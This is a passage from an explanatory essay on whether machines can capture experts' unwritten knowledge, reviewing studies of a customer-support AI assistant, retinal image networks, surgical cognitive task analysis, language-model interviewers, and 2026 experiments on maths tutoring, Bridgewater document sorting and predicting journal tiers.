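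Agents got the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who did not yet have it. Managers chose the order, which may have introduced some bias, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

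The economists take this as a sign that the assistant picked up the best agents' habits and passed them on. That would explain why the best agents gained nothing, since the assistant was offering them their own methods. Messages from high-skill and low-skill agents also became more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in meaning, and the low-skill agents changed their writing more. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had been following its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the text comparison "only suggestive", and the estimates from the outages are noisy.

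Another possible explanation is that the assistant mostly helped people find answers that the company had already written down. It saved the most time, about 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves suggest that links to documents may be especially useful where an agent would otherwise have to search. Top agents would also gain little if this explanation were right, because they already know what the documents contain. The outages don't rule it out, since an agent can remember a documented answer as easily as a colleague's trick.

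If the rival reading is right, the company partly relearned from examples what it could have looked up. An essay in Communications of the ACM criticizes this habit, comparing it to joining a firm, refusing to read its operating procedures and trying to work them out by observation instead.

Documents can't easily explain why customers became noticeably more polite and made almost a quarter fewer requests to speak to a manager. But these changes may not have come from the best agents' example either. GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of courteous English before it was trained on any support chats, and the developer had trained the assistant to favour empathetic replies. To separate these sources, a company would have to give some agents only the document links and others only the suggested replies, with and without the extra weight on top performers.

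A later trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, lends some support to the sceptics. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report on 5,940 fairly new agents, about half of whom, chosen at random, had an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Those with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 per cent faster and got slightly better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem as often as other agents' customers did. If the assistant had spread the best agents' skill at solving problems, repeat contacts should have fallen. But Alibaba's agents worked from fairly standard procedures, so there may have been little of that skill to spread, and those with the assistant used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The top fifth of agents did worse with the assistant, possibly because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

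The economists have softened their claim. The 2023 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), referred to spreading the "potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers", but the abstract of the later version omits the phrase. Brynjolfsson has since told Big Think that AI plausibly learns from codified examples, as students do, while senior employees know unwritten tricks of the trade. A paper he wrote with Chandar and Chen, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), gives this as a possible explanation for why AI seems to have hurt young workers' job prospects most.

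The two positions are compatible. The support company's transcripts recorded whatever its best agents did in a chat, even if nobody had written it up as advice, but most senior employees leave no such transcript of their work. Researchers have also looked for unwritten expertise in records from tutoring, investment and academic journals.

### Cues that no expert knew

A machine can also find cues in a record that no expert has noticed. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Among other things, it learned to tell men's eyes from women's. Given one photograph of each, it could pick out the man's about 97 times in 100. Eye specialists who had looked at such pictures throughout their careers had not suspected that this was possible,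 and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they do no better than chance.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result using software that required no programming. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5 per cent of photographs from the collection it had learned from, and in 78.6 per cent from an eye hospital where many patients had damage near the centre of the retina.

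Researchers then looked for the cues, and *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes several, including the position of an artery, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. A formula that combined such features ranked pairs of young adults correctly about 78 per cent of the time, much less often than the networks did. So people have put only part of what the networks use into words.

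The network's correct answers came from the patients' records, though, so it was not imitating doctors. If it had been trained to copy the specialists' answers, it would have learned only to guess as they did.

### Learning from results

The retina case shows why the source of the correct answers matters. Imitation learning treats the expert's action as correct by definition, so if the learner finds a better action, training pushes it back towards the expert's. A learner scored on results doesn't have this limit, because a better action earns a higher score whether or not an expert would have chosen it.

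Results can help even when a cue is missing. If a wrong cut in the invented surgeon example does ten times as much harm as a needless stop, the imitator, which always cuts, makes 30 wrong cuts in 100 cases and does 300 units of harm. A learner that always stops and calls for help makes 70 needless stops and does 70 units. The second learner does less harm even though it still cannot feel the tissue and agrees with the surgeon less often. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that information missing from the record can make expert data useless for imitation, but that a learner that also receives rewards can still use that data and reach the best possible behaviour.

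The results a machine needs to learn by trial and error can be hard to get. No hospital, for example, would let a machine try out cuts on patients to see which ones heal, the way a chess program tries out moves. Developers can combine imitation with trial and error, training the machine on recordings of experts until it is competent and then having it improve further through scored attempts, perhaps in a simulator.

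A model trained only to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only to predict moves in records of human chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in those records. It did so by choosing the moves it rated most likely, which filtered out individual players' occasional blunders. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model draws on whichever expert is good at a given problem, and from skill generalisation, in which it combines what different experts know to answer questions that none of them could.

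A majority vote illustrates how denoising works. If three doctors are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if all three learned the same mistaken rule at medical school, a machine that copies them will learn it too, and only the patients' results could reveal the mistake.

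## The case that experts can be questioned until they tell

Learning from what experts do requires recordings, and in most professions nobody has made them. Asking the experts is often easier. The people who developed cognitive task analysis think questioning works much better than one would expect from Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. In their view, experts leave out much of what they know because long practice has made it automatic or because it seems too obvious to mention. A trained interviewer can recover much of it by asking about particular cases, as PUFF's engineers did with their lung specialist. The best measurements come from surgery, where researchers have compared what surgeons say while teaching with what they say when questioned.

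### What good teachers leave out

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers. Each surgeon taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a junior doctor who only watched. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as they could. Afterwards they interviewed the surgeons, drew up a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decisions, and compared the teaching with both.

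While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46 to 61 per cent of the steps. They had explained how to carry out only 26 to 50 per cent of them, and had described 25 to 43 per cent of the decisions.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues attribute the gaps to automatic skill and write that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps. If that were so, interviews could not recover them. But the surgeons supplied missing steps when questioned, so they must have either kept the knowledge or worked it out again. A surgeon who works out afterwards why she did something may be wrong, just as another observer may be.

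Some of the missing items were probably never tacit. The checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. A surgeon who doesn't mention consent while guiding a camera through the bowel still knows about it. The percentages therefore measure what the surgeons told the junior doctors, which may be much less than they could have told them.

### How the questioning works

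Cognitive task analysis exists in more than 100 versions, but when the aim is to teach or assess a procedure, the work usually goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst reads manuals, watches the work or films of it, and divides it into stages.
2. An expert describes the whole task from memory, without interruption.
3. The analyst goes back through the account and asks at each stage what the expert noticed, what they took it to mean, what else they might have done, and where a beginner would go wrong.
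4. The analyst writes up the answers as a procedure, and the expert corrects it.
5. The analyst merges the procedures of several experts into one document.
6. The experts check the merged document and settle their disagreements.

For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons about the open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway for a patient who cannot breathe. The interviewers asked each surgeon about the reasons for and against operating, the equipment, the actions, and when they would choose one alternative over another. Each surgeon reviewed their own account and later the merged one.

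Surgical societies now do this on a larger scale. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a European and an American society agreed to build tests of surgical skill. Two to four experts first break the operation down using videos from several surgeons and hospitals. Analysts then interview other experts, typically more than 15, over three to six months. To settle disagreements, the surgeons separately rate each statement as mandatory, optional or prohibited, then rate again after seeing the group's results, usually until 70 per cent agree. The societies want the resulting tests to suit automated assessment too.

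Voting keeps one surgeon's bad habits out of the document, but it may also exclude a good technique that only one outstanding surgeon uses. The method is slow, too. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, so the knowledge acquisition bottleneck of the 1980s remains.

### Questions for different kinds of work

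The best-established variant is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed to study decisions made under pressure. The expert recalls one difficult incident, and the interviewer spends up to two hours going through it with them. The interviewer first establishes the order of events, then asks what the expert noticed at each point and how they interpreted it. The method suits rare and dangerous cases, which an observer might wait months to see.

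*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reviews the evidence for this interview method. In some studies, people described an incident in the same way three and five months after the first interview. When researchers used the method with nurses, other nurses judged the findings accurate, and the findings included expertise missing from the training materials. The nurses' judgement is better evidence than the consistent descriptions, because the air force instructors could have repeated their wrong scanning order just as consistently.

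Militello led the development of another variant, applied cognitive task analysis, for the US Navy, which wanted something that course designers could use without training in psychology. It has three parts, which interviewers can use separately:

- In the task diagram, the expert divides a job into three to six steps and identifies those that need difficult thinking. This takes about 20 minutes.
- In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as spotting something abnormal, improvising, or working around unreliable equipment.
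- In the simulation interview, the expert works through an invented incident and then answers questions about it. The interviewer doesn't have to coax a suitable story out of anyone.

To test the method, Militello gave psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop. Afterwards, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Specialists in each field and cognitive psychologists rated the material the students gathered as accurate and relevant, but the ratings do not show how much the students missed.

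In video-cued recall, the interviewer bases questions on a recording of the expert's own work. This is useful for fast manual work, where the expert would otherwise forget details or describe them as neater than they were. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues based their interviews on the colonoscopy films. Analysts often mix methods. *Designing for implementation*, a study of how trauma staff in Alberta screen patients for partner violence, used the critical decision method for unusual cases and cognitive task analysis for routine ones.

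### Counting the missing steps

The most detailed count of omissions is for cricothyrotomy. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching the operation and then interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three more surgeons and compiled a reference list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and five decisions.

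While teaching, the experts left out on average 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. In the interviews, they described 44 per cent of the list from free recall and 66 per cent after the interviewer prompted them.

The figures for teaching add up to about 18 of the 46 items, and free recall produced 20, so letting the surgeons talk at leisure, away from their pupils, made little difference. The prompts added another 11 items, which is good evidence that the method of questioning matters and that an expert's first answer is a poor measure of what they can say.

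Even after the prompts, the average surgeon left out a third of the items on the list. The researchers could fill in those items only because other surgeons mentioned them. A company that interviews only its best expert should therefore expect gaps, however good the interviewer.

But the study covered only three surgeons at one university, one operation and a list of five decisions. Surgeons also differ in how they operate, so an apparent omission may sometimes be a step that the surgeon doesn't take.

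A deeper limitation is that the researchers made the reference list by interviewing surgeons. Any part of the skill that no surgeon could put into words is missing from the list, so nobody could be counted as having left it out. If the operation takes 60 pieces of knowledge and surgeons can state only 46, an expert who describes 31 would score about 67 per cent against the list but would have given only 52 per cent of what she knows. The study shows that questioning gets more out of surgeons than teaching does, but it cannot show how much remains that nobody could say. To find that out, researchers would need a source other than surgeons' words, such as film, force measurements or patients' results.

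The printed checklists give some idea of what is missing. One item in the cricothyrotomy checklist is to confirm the position of the membrane by touch, with no description of what it feels like. In the colonoscopy study, 11 of the 16 listed decisions begin with "determine", including one to determine "how much you can push without causing harm". A trainee who reads this learns that there is a judgement to make and that it matters, but not how to make it.

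Better questioning might have drawn out more. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* reports an analysis of transcripts from an expert interviewer, who treated words like "determine" as a sign that the answer might be incomplete and a cue to ask what the person perceives. A surgeon might then mention the patient's discomfort or the way the picture stops advancing. It is much less clear whether she could also describe the resistance she feels in her hand in words that someone else could act on.

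### Whether trainees perform better

If interviews recover real expertise, people taught from them should do the job better. Campbell and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two kinds of training. Twelve learned the cricothyrotomy from slides, a script and a practice guide based on the interviews, and 14 had the usual lecture, demonstration and practice. Five surgeons who did not know each trainee's group then watched them operate on a model.

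The trainees taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 points on a 19-point checklist, compared with 15.14 for the others, and they were more confident. The biggest gap was in recognising when not to operate, where they rated themselves 9.0 out of 10 and the others 5.1. This fits the finding that experts tend to leave out decisions. But the two groups' scores on a written knowledge test did not differ significantly.

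The trial favoured the new teaching in two ways. The lessons and the scoring checklist came from the same interviews, so the group taught the new way had in effect studied the marking scheme. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed, while the other instructor had not seen the material. The result shows that trainees can learn and carry out what surgeons say under questioning, but it is weaker evidence that they would treat a choking patient better.

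*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 such studies with 327 participants in total, but could combine the results of only five. Trainees taught from the interviews scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge and 2.06 higher on technical performance than those taught conventionally. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the difference in technical performance puts the average trainee taught from the interviews ahead of about 98 per cent of those taught conventionally.

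That is suspiciously large. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites an earlier meta-analysis, not confined to surgery, with an average effect of 0.87, which is still considerable. Edwards and colleagues point out that some trials compared unlike things. In one, the trainees taught from interviews had an interactive multimedia tool, while the others had a technical manual. Only one study reported results for patients, who were having a catheter placed in a large vein. Two complications occurred among patients of the conventionally taught doctors and none among patients of the doctors taught from interviews, too few to show whether the methods differ.

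The two studies that enrolled only medical students found no significant benefit in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use this kind of instruction. Ryle's chess player had the same trouble with his maxims. If Edwards and colleagues are right, an expert's words add to a skill the learner has already begun to acquire by practice, and a machine given only the checklist may be in the same position as the medical students.

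### Language models as interviewers

A language model could cut those 30 hours of work by asking the questions. Roudiere and Lento, in *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents* (2026), tried this at a French consulting firm that asked its consultants to write up the lessons of their projects every three months. After a year, the firm had received only a quarter of the 1,200 reports it expected. The consultants could have written down the missing lessons but mostly hadn't got round to it.

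In one system, one copy of a small language model asks the questions and a second writes the report. A third scores the draft against a list of requirements and picks what to ask about next. Twelve consultants finished their reports in 94 minutes on average, compared with four to five hours when writing them manually. The reports scored 6.84 out of 10, while the best group of manually written ones averaged 6.47, but the same model that wrote the reports also graded them. Consultants found invented content in some of the reports, and seven of the 12 locked a section to make the system stop asking about it.

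Software developers have a related problem, because customers often cannot say unprompted what they need from a program. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews these customers. According to Roudiere and Lento's summary, it uncovered about 70 per cent of the requirements in 33 simulated interviews and made mistakes about as often as trained human interviewers. But the researchers had fixed the requirements in advance, so they were testing whether the chatbot asked about everything on a known list, which is easier than drawing out knowledge that nobody has yet put into words.

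Results from real workplaces are more mixed. *Delegating Process Knowledge Acquisition To Domain Experts Through Large Language Models* (Schinckus, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 sessions with 25 people in three Belgian organisations and identifies 15 difficulties. One was getting accounts at the same level of detail, which human analysts normally handle without comment.

A fluent interview can also fail to reveal how a person would decide. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. A second model that had read a person's whole interview predicted their answers with 40.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.2 per cent when it knew nothing about them. Guessing the most common answer scored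 40.7 per cent. Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than fixed ones. The interviews did, however, help the model guess people's personality types.

These were private moral choices, so the result doesn't apply directly to surgeons or claims assessors, but it does support asking about specific cases. The interviewer asked about ten broad areas of a person's psychology and never about the kinds of decision the second model had to predict. In 85 per cent of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues examined, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

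Interviewing is itself a largely tacit skill, and researchers have begun trying to teach it to machines. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes a model built with the founder of a method for getting people to describe their inner experience. The developers replayed the participants' side of old interviews and compared the model's next response with the human expert's. They evaluated the model only qualitatively because no numerical standard for such interviews existed.

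None of these researchers repeated the surgical experiment with a machine asking the questions. They could easily have a current language model interview surgeons about the cricothyrotomy and count how many of the 46 items it gets from each. Roudiere and Lento's model was small and is now well out of date, so a newer one would probably invent less and repeat itself less, though it would still depend on what surgeons can say.

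### Where the three views part

Everyone accepts that experts know more than they have written down, and the disagreements are mostly about checkable facts. People who want machines to learn by watching assume that experts' behaviour shows what their words leave out. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this from mathematics tutoring. For bodily skill, learning by watching depends on whether sensors can record what a hand feels, which interviewers have so far mostly described with phrases like "by touch". Interviewers have to show that putting a skill into words doesn't distort it. Both groups also have to show that what they capture still works in unfamiliar cases and after changes in what the profession accepts. And both need the cooperation of experts, whether unpaid or hired to produce training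 data, who may see little reason to help build a system that could replace them.

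## Do records of decisions teach more than experts' explanations?

Researchers can test this by giving a machine experts' explanations, then records of their decisions, and comparing the results. Three studies from 2026 come close to this, using maths tutors, investors and academic journals. Records led to better results in all three, but how much better depends on the quality of the explanations and on what the researchers counted as a right answer.

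### Tutors' rules and tutors' replies

In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 700 examples from past online lessons in which a primary school pupil made a mistake and a novice tutor replied. Experienced teachers then wrote the reply they would have given to each mistake.

Wang and colleagues also used cognitive task analysis to question two experienced teachers over several months about what they noticed in a mistake, how they wanted to react and why. This produced a three-step framework, which two more teachers checked. The tutor first identifies the pupil's type of error, such as a guess or a careless slip. The tutor then picks a strategy from a list that includes hints, simpler questions and encouragement, and finally decides what the strategy should achieve.

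Cho and colleagues tested this framework against the teachers' actual replies. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 of the exchanges, each with the novice's reply and the expert's, and asked it to extract how the experts thought. It produced a list of steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, clarifying the concept and inviting another attempt. GPT-4o then replied to mistakes in 122 exchanges it had not seen, using the list, the framework or no guidance. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, for care and for how human they sounded.

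GPT-4o scored 0.246 points higher on average with its own list than with the teachers' framework. When the researchers had it compress the list into three steps to match the framework, the score fell by 0.093 points and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. Some of the framework's disadvantage may therefore have come from its format.

The researchers also tried the guidance on 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each person read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' replies to the same mistakes. The framework cut the gap to 0.43 points, and the model's list closed it. After adjustment for differences between participants, the gap was 0.517 points smaller with the list than with the framework.

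Most of the improvement was in tone. Care accounted for about 60 per cent of the list's lead over the framework in GPT-4o's own replies, and the gain in usefulness was too small to rule out chance. Among the novices, the list raised scores for care by 0.82 points more than the framework did, but made no significant difference to usefulness. This is probably because the list's second step is for the tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60 per cent of the replies written with the list opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The framework also includes encouragement, but only as one of about ten options.

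Cho and colleagues take their result as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell. However, the teachers had told their interviewers about encouragement, and every step on the model's list is a plain sentence that an experienced teacher could have said. The study is better evidence that interviewers can organise experts' poor explanations than that experts can't explain what they know.

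The researchers also gave GPT-4o some general tutoring tips from an American college's website, and its replies scored about as well overall as they had with the list. Replies written with the list scored 0.40 points higher for usefulness, while those written with the tips scored higher for care. The researchers repeated the experiment with two later models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guidance based on the exchanges again beat the framework, but guidance that these models wrote without seeing any exchanges did about as well. For GPT-4o, seeing the exchanges had added 0.284 points. The newer models may already have learned from general text most of what they could learn from the records.

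### Whether to trust the scores

GPT-4o scored the replies, so Cho and colleagues checked its scores by asking eight people with tutoring experience to rate a sample of 40. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.71 overall, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for care but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more to a pupil who is stuck. The sample ranged from novices' replies to experts', so the agreement shows that GPT-4o could broadly tell good replies from bad ones, but not that it was right about differences as small as a quarter of a point. Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave similar results as the scorer, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o's scores were biased towards its own prose.

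GPT-4o also rated the replies it wrote with the list 0.675 points above the expert teachers' own. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, however, human teachers compared replies without knowing who wrote them and rated the experts' above GPT-4's, whatever help GPT-4 had received. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the models differed and Cho and colleagues had changed the definition of usefulness to penalise giving the answer away. But the GPT-4 replies that the human teachers rated lower often praised the pupil's effort without dealing with the mistake, and a scoring system that gives points for praise such as "Good try" may reward replies that do little to help the pupil.

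Cho and colleagues also used the framework differently from its designers, Wang and colleagues, who had teachers choose an option at each step for each mistake. GPT-4 wrote much better replies when it received those choices. Cho and colleagues supplied only the list of options. Leaving out the choices probably mattered little to the model, since GPT-4 had done about as well with its own choices as with the teachers'. It may have mattered more to novices, who had to work through more than twenty options on first reading.

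### Sorting an investor's reading

Investors at Bridgewater, an American hedge fund, must decide which of the many documents they receive are worth reading. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes an attempt by Bridgewater researchers to automate this job. They tested six tasks. Three required judging relevance, such as whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading. The other three mostly required finding boilerplate, the standard text that recurs across documents.

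The investors found all six tasks trivial but struggled to explain how they did them. For example, they would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland and read one about his threat of new tariffs on China, although both concern geopolitics and finance.

Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini agreed with the investors only about 50 per cent of the time when the prompt just stated the task. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s after the experts wrote fuller instructions and suggested dividing relevant articles into interesting and uninteresting ones. News of a small company's share listing, for example, is financial but of little use to someone who invests based on the state of whole economies. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2 per cent, and software that searches for better prompts brought no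 further gain.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, on documents labelled with the right answers. Its accuracy rose from 44.8 to 84.7 per cent. It made 15.3 mistakes per 100 documents, compared with 21.8 for GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run as the frontier models, the most capable on the market.

The records taught more than the explanations, but the explanations also worked fairly well. Written instructions improved the frontier models by about 25 points, and the fine-tuned Qwen model finished 6.5 points ahead of the best of them. That lead depended on changes to the training method, such as alternating between tasks from one batch of examples to the next. With a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the labels, Qwen reached only 73.5 per cent, below GPT-5.5 with good instructions. A firm that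 collected its experts' decisions and trained a model in the ordinary way might therefore have done better to write a good prompt.

The researchers did not report how many documents they tested or how uncertain the scores are. A lead of 6.5 points could be luck if they tested 200 documents, but almost certainly not if they tested 2,000. They also did not describe questioning the investors case by case, as PUFF's engineers did with their lung specialist. The 78.2 per cent therefore reflects what the experts wrote in a prompt, and a good interviewer might have got much more from them.

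Both companies also had something to gain. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service the researchers used to train the model, and Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* says the fund aims to build "a fully functional artificial investor". The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison is not independent. The researchers chose the tasks, supplied the correct answers and wrote the prompts for the rival models.

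### Finding the wrong labels

The Bridgewater researchers had first tried to save money by buying labels from contractors who were not investors. Models trained on these labels did badly, and the researchers found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so they used a shortcut:

1. Train a model on the contractors' labels.
2. Have the model label the same documents again.
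3. Send investors only the documents on which the model and the contractors disagree.
4. Correct those labels and train a new model.

If a model's prediction still differs from a label it was trained on, either the document is hard to label or the label doesn't fit the pattern in the rest.

The shortcut catches scattered errors but can miss shared ones. Suppose contractors mislabel 150 of 1,000 documents. In 100 cases they were careless, and a model that has learned the general pattern labels most of those documents differently. In the other 50 they all made the same mistake, marking every small share listing as interesting. The model learns this mistake as a rule, so its labels match the contractors' and no investor sees those documents. To catch such errors, investors would also have to check a random sample of the documents where the model's and contractors' labels match.

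### Predicting which journal published an idea

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, studied a harder judgement, whether a research idea is worth pursuing. They collected published articles from eight fields, including psychology, economics and management, and used a language model to reduce each to a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the findings, authors and journal. One pitch proposed testing whether listing video gaming on a CV affects how employers see an applicant. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers by standing, and the task was to identify the tier of the journal that had published the article behind each pitch. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

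The researchers fine-tuned small models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field, each with a one-word label for its tier. They tested the models on other pitches, all from articles published after June 2025. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also rated the pitches, with about three ratings per pitch. Their votes tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. For the other 89, the most common rating matched the journal's tier 41.6 per cent of the time. Eleven frontier models, given written criteria for novelty and usefulness, averaged 31.1 per cent. The best fine-tuned model reached 59.2 per cent.

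The comparison was not quite fair to the editors. The researchers asked them to rate the quality of the idea, whereas the fine-tuned models had learned to predict which journal had published it. An editor who gave a low rating to an idea from a leading journal because they found it dull was marked wrong. The editors also had to judge a paragraph without the results, which they would see when deciding whether to publish. Their individual ratings agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance, although they agreed better on the rough order.

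The frontier models had a different problem. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of them in a single tier. When the researchers showed models two pitches and asked which was better, the gap narrowed considerably:

| | Right tier out of four | Better of two pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |
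| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |

Even without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the better pitch 76.0 per cent of the time. General models evidently learn a good deal about which ideas reach better journals before any fine-tuning, which seems to have taught them mainly where the field separates one tier from the next. A prompt with a few dozen pitches already sorted into tiers might have taught them some of that. Gong and colleagues put no examples in any prompt because they thought examples would introduce irrelevant differences. They therefore compared models fine-tuned on thousands of examples with models given none, which leaves open whether fine-tuning was necessary.

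In May 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.5 in all eight fields. It averaged 32.4 per cent when it answered at once, only about four points more than GPT-5.2, and 30.9 per cent when it reasoned at length first. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason towards the right tier in management. This produced a score of 40.3 per cent, well below that from direct fine-tuning. The result fits the view that spelling out reasons is a poor way to reach some judgements, though it comes from only one training set-up in one field.

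The fine-tuned models tended to be more confident when they were right. Across the eight fields, the most confident tenth of their answers were correct 94.6 per cent of the time on average. Editors' confidence, by contrast, was almost unrelated to whether they had matched the journal. Gong and colleagues therefore propose using the models to sort submissions and leaving the uncertain ones to people.

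### Prestige, topic and fashion

A journal's tier is a measurable proxy for the quality the researchers care about. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a good idea may end up in a minor journal because the study was poor, and that a modest idea may reach a leading one through excellent methods and writing. Luck with reviewers matters too. These factors make the labels less reliable and limit how well any model can score. A more serious problem arises if tier correlates with something that is easy to detect in a pitch but unrelated to quality.

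Topic is the most likely explanation. In psychology, the bottom tier includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*, so a model could learn to put pitches about childbirth there regardless of their quality. The economics results also suggest that topic matters. The bottom two tiers include journals of agricultural, cultural and health economics, and when the best model chose one of those tiers, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time. But it correctly placed only 46 per cent of the pitches from the five leading journals, and put most of the rest in the second tier. The top two tiers overlap more in subject, so topic would be less help in telling them apart.

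Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues can't be enough, because models without fine-tuning scored near chance even though they had probably read about journal rankings. But unlike fine-tuning, the main prompts gave those models no reason to mark down research on infants, because they asked about an idea's contribution. When the researchers named journals in the prompt in a side test, the frontier models often matched pitches to journals by style and topic. The researchers therefore excluded that prompt from the main comparison, and they report that it did not close the gap with the fine-tuned models. Still, a fine-tuned model may take the same shortcut without writing out any reasoning that would reveal it. Researchers could check this by comparing only pitches on the same topic, or by measuring how well a model predicts the journal tier from a few topic words.

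The models may also have learned the taste of a particular period. One trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 per cent on the recent pitches, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3 per cent. The version trained on older articles put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues think that standards rose as journals received more submissions. Alternatively, subjects that seemed fresh in 2016 may no longer seem so.

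Gong and colleagues say their models captured what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. This is partly right, because the models learned part of a community's standard without belonging to the community, using decisions that its own members could not reliably predict. But the older model's decline fits Collins's point that such standards keep changing.

Other researchers have used citations as the proxy. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas had received more citations. Gong and colleagues correctly object that citations build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige, but their own labels consist only of journal prestige.

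### Agreement is not success

No outside group appears to have repeated any of the three experiments, but two papers describe related results. In *ReviewGuard* (2026), small models trained on citations ranked papers better than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 did when prompted, though those three models are old. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) mentions an earlier test in which ChatGPT could not reliably predict reviewers' decisions from titles and abstracts.

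On this evidence, decisions contain information that experts' written instructions leave out. The finance and journal studies are the best support for this, because small or cheap models trained on decisions beat stronger models that had only instructions. It is much less certain that decisions also contain more than experts could say under patient questioning. Only the tutoring study used a serious interview method, and the advantage there came mostly from saying "Good try" first.

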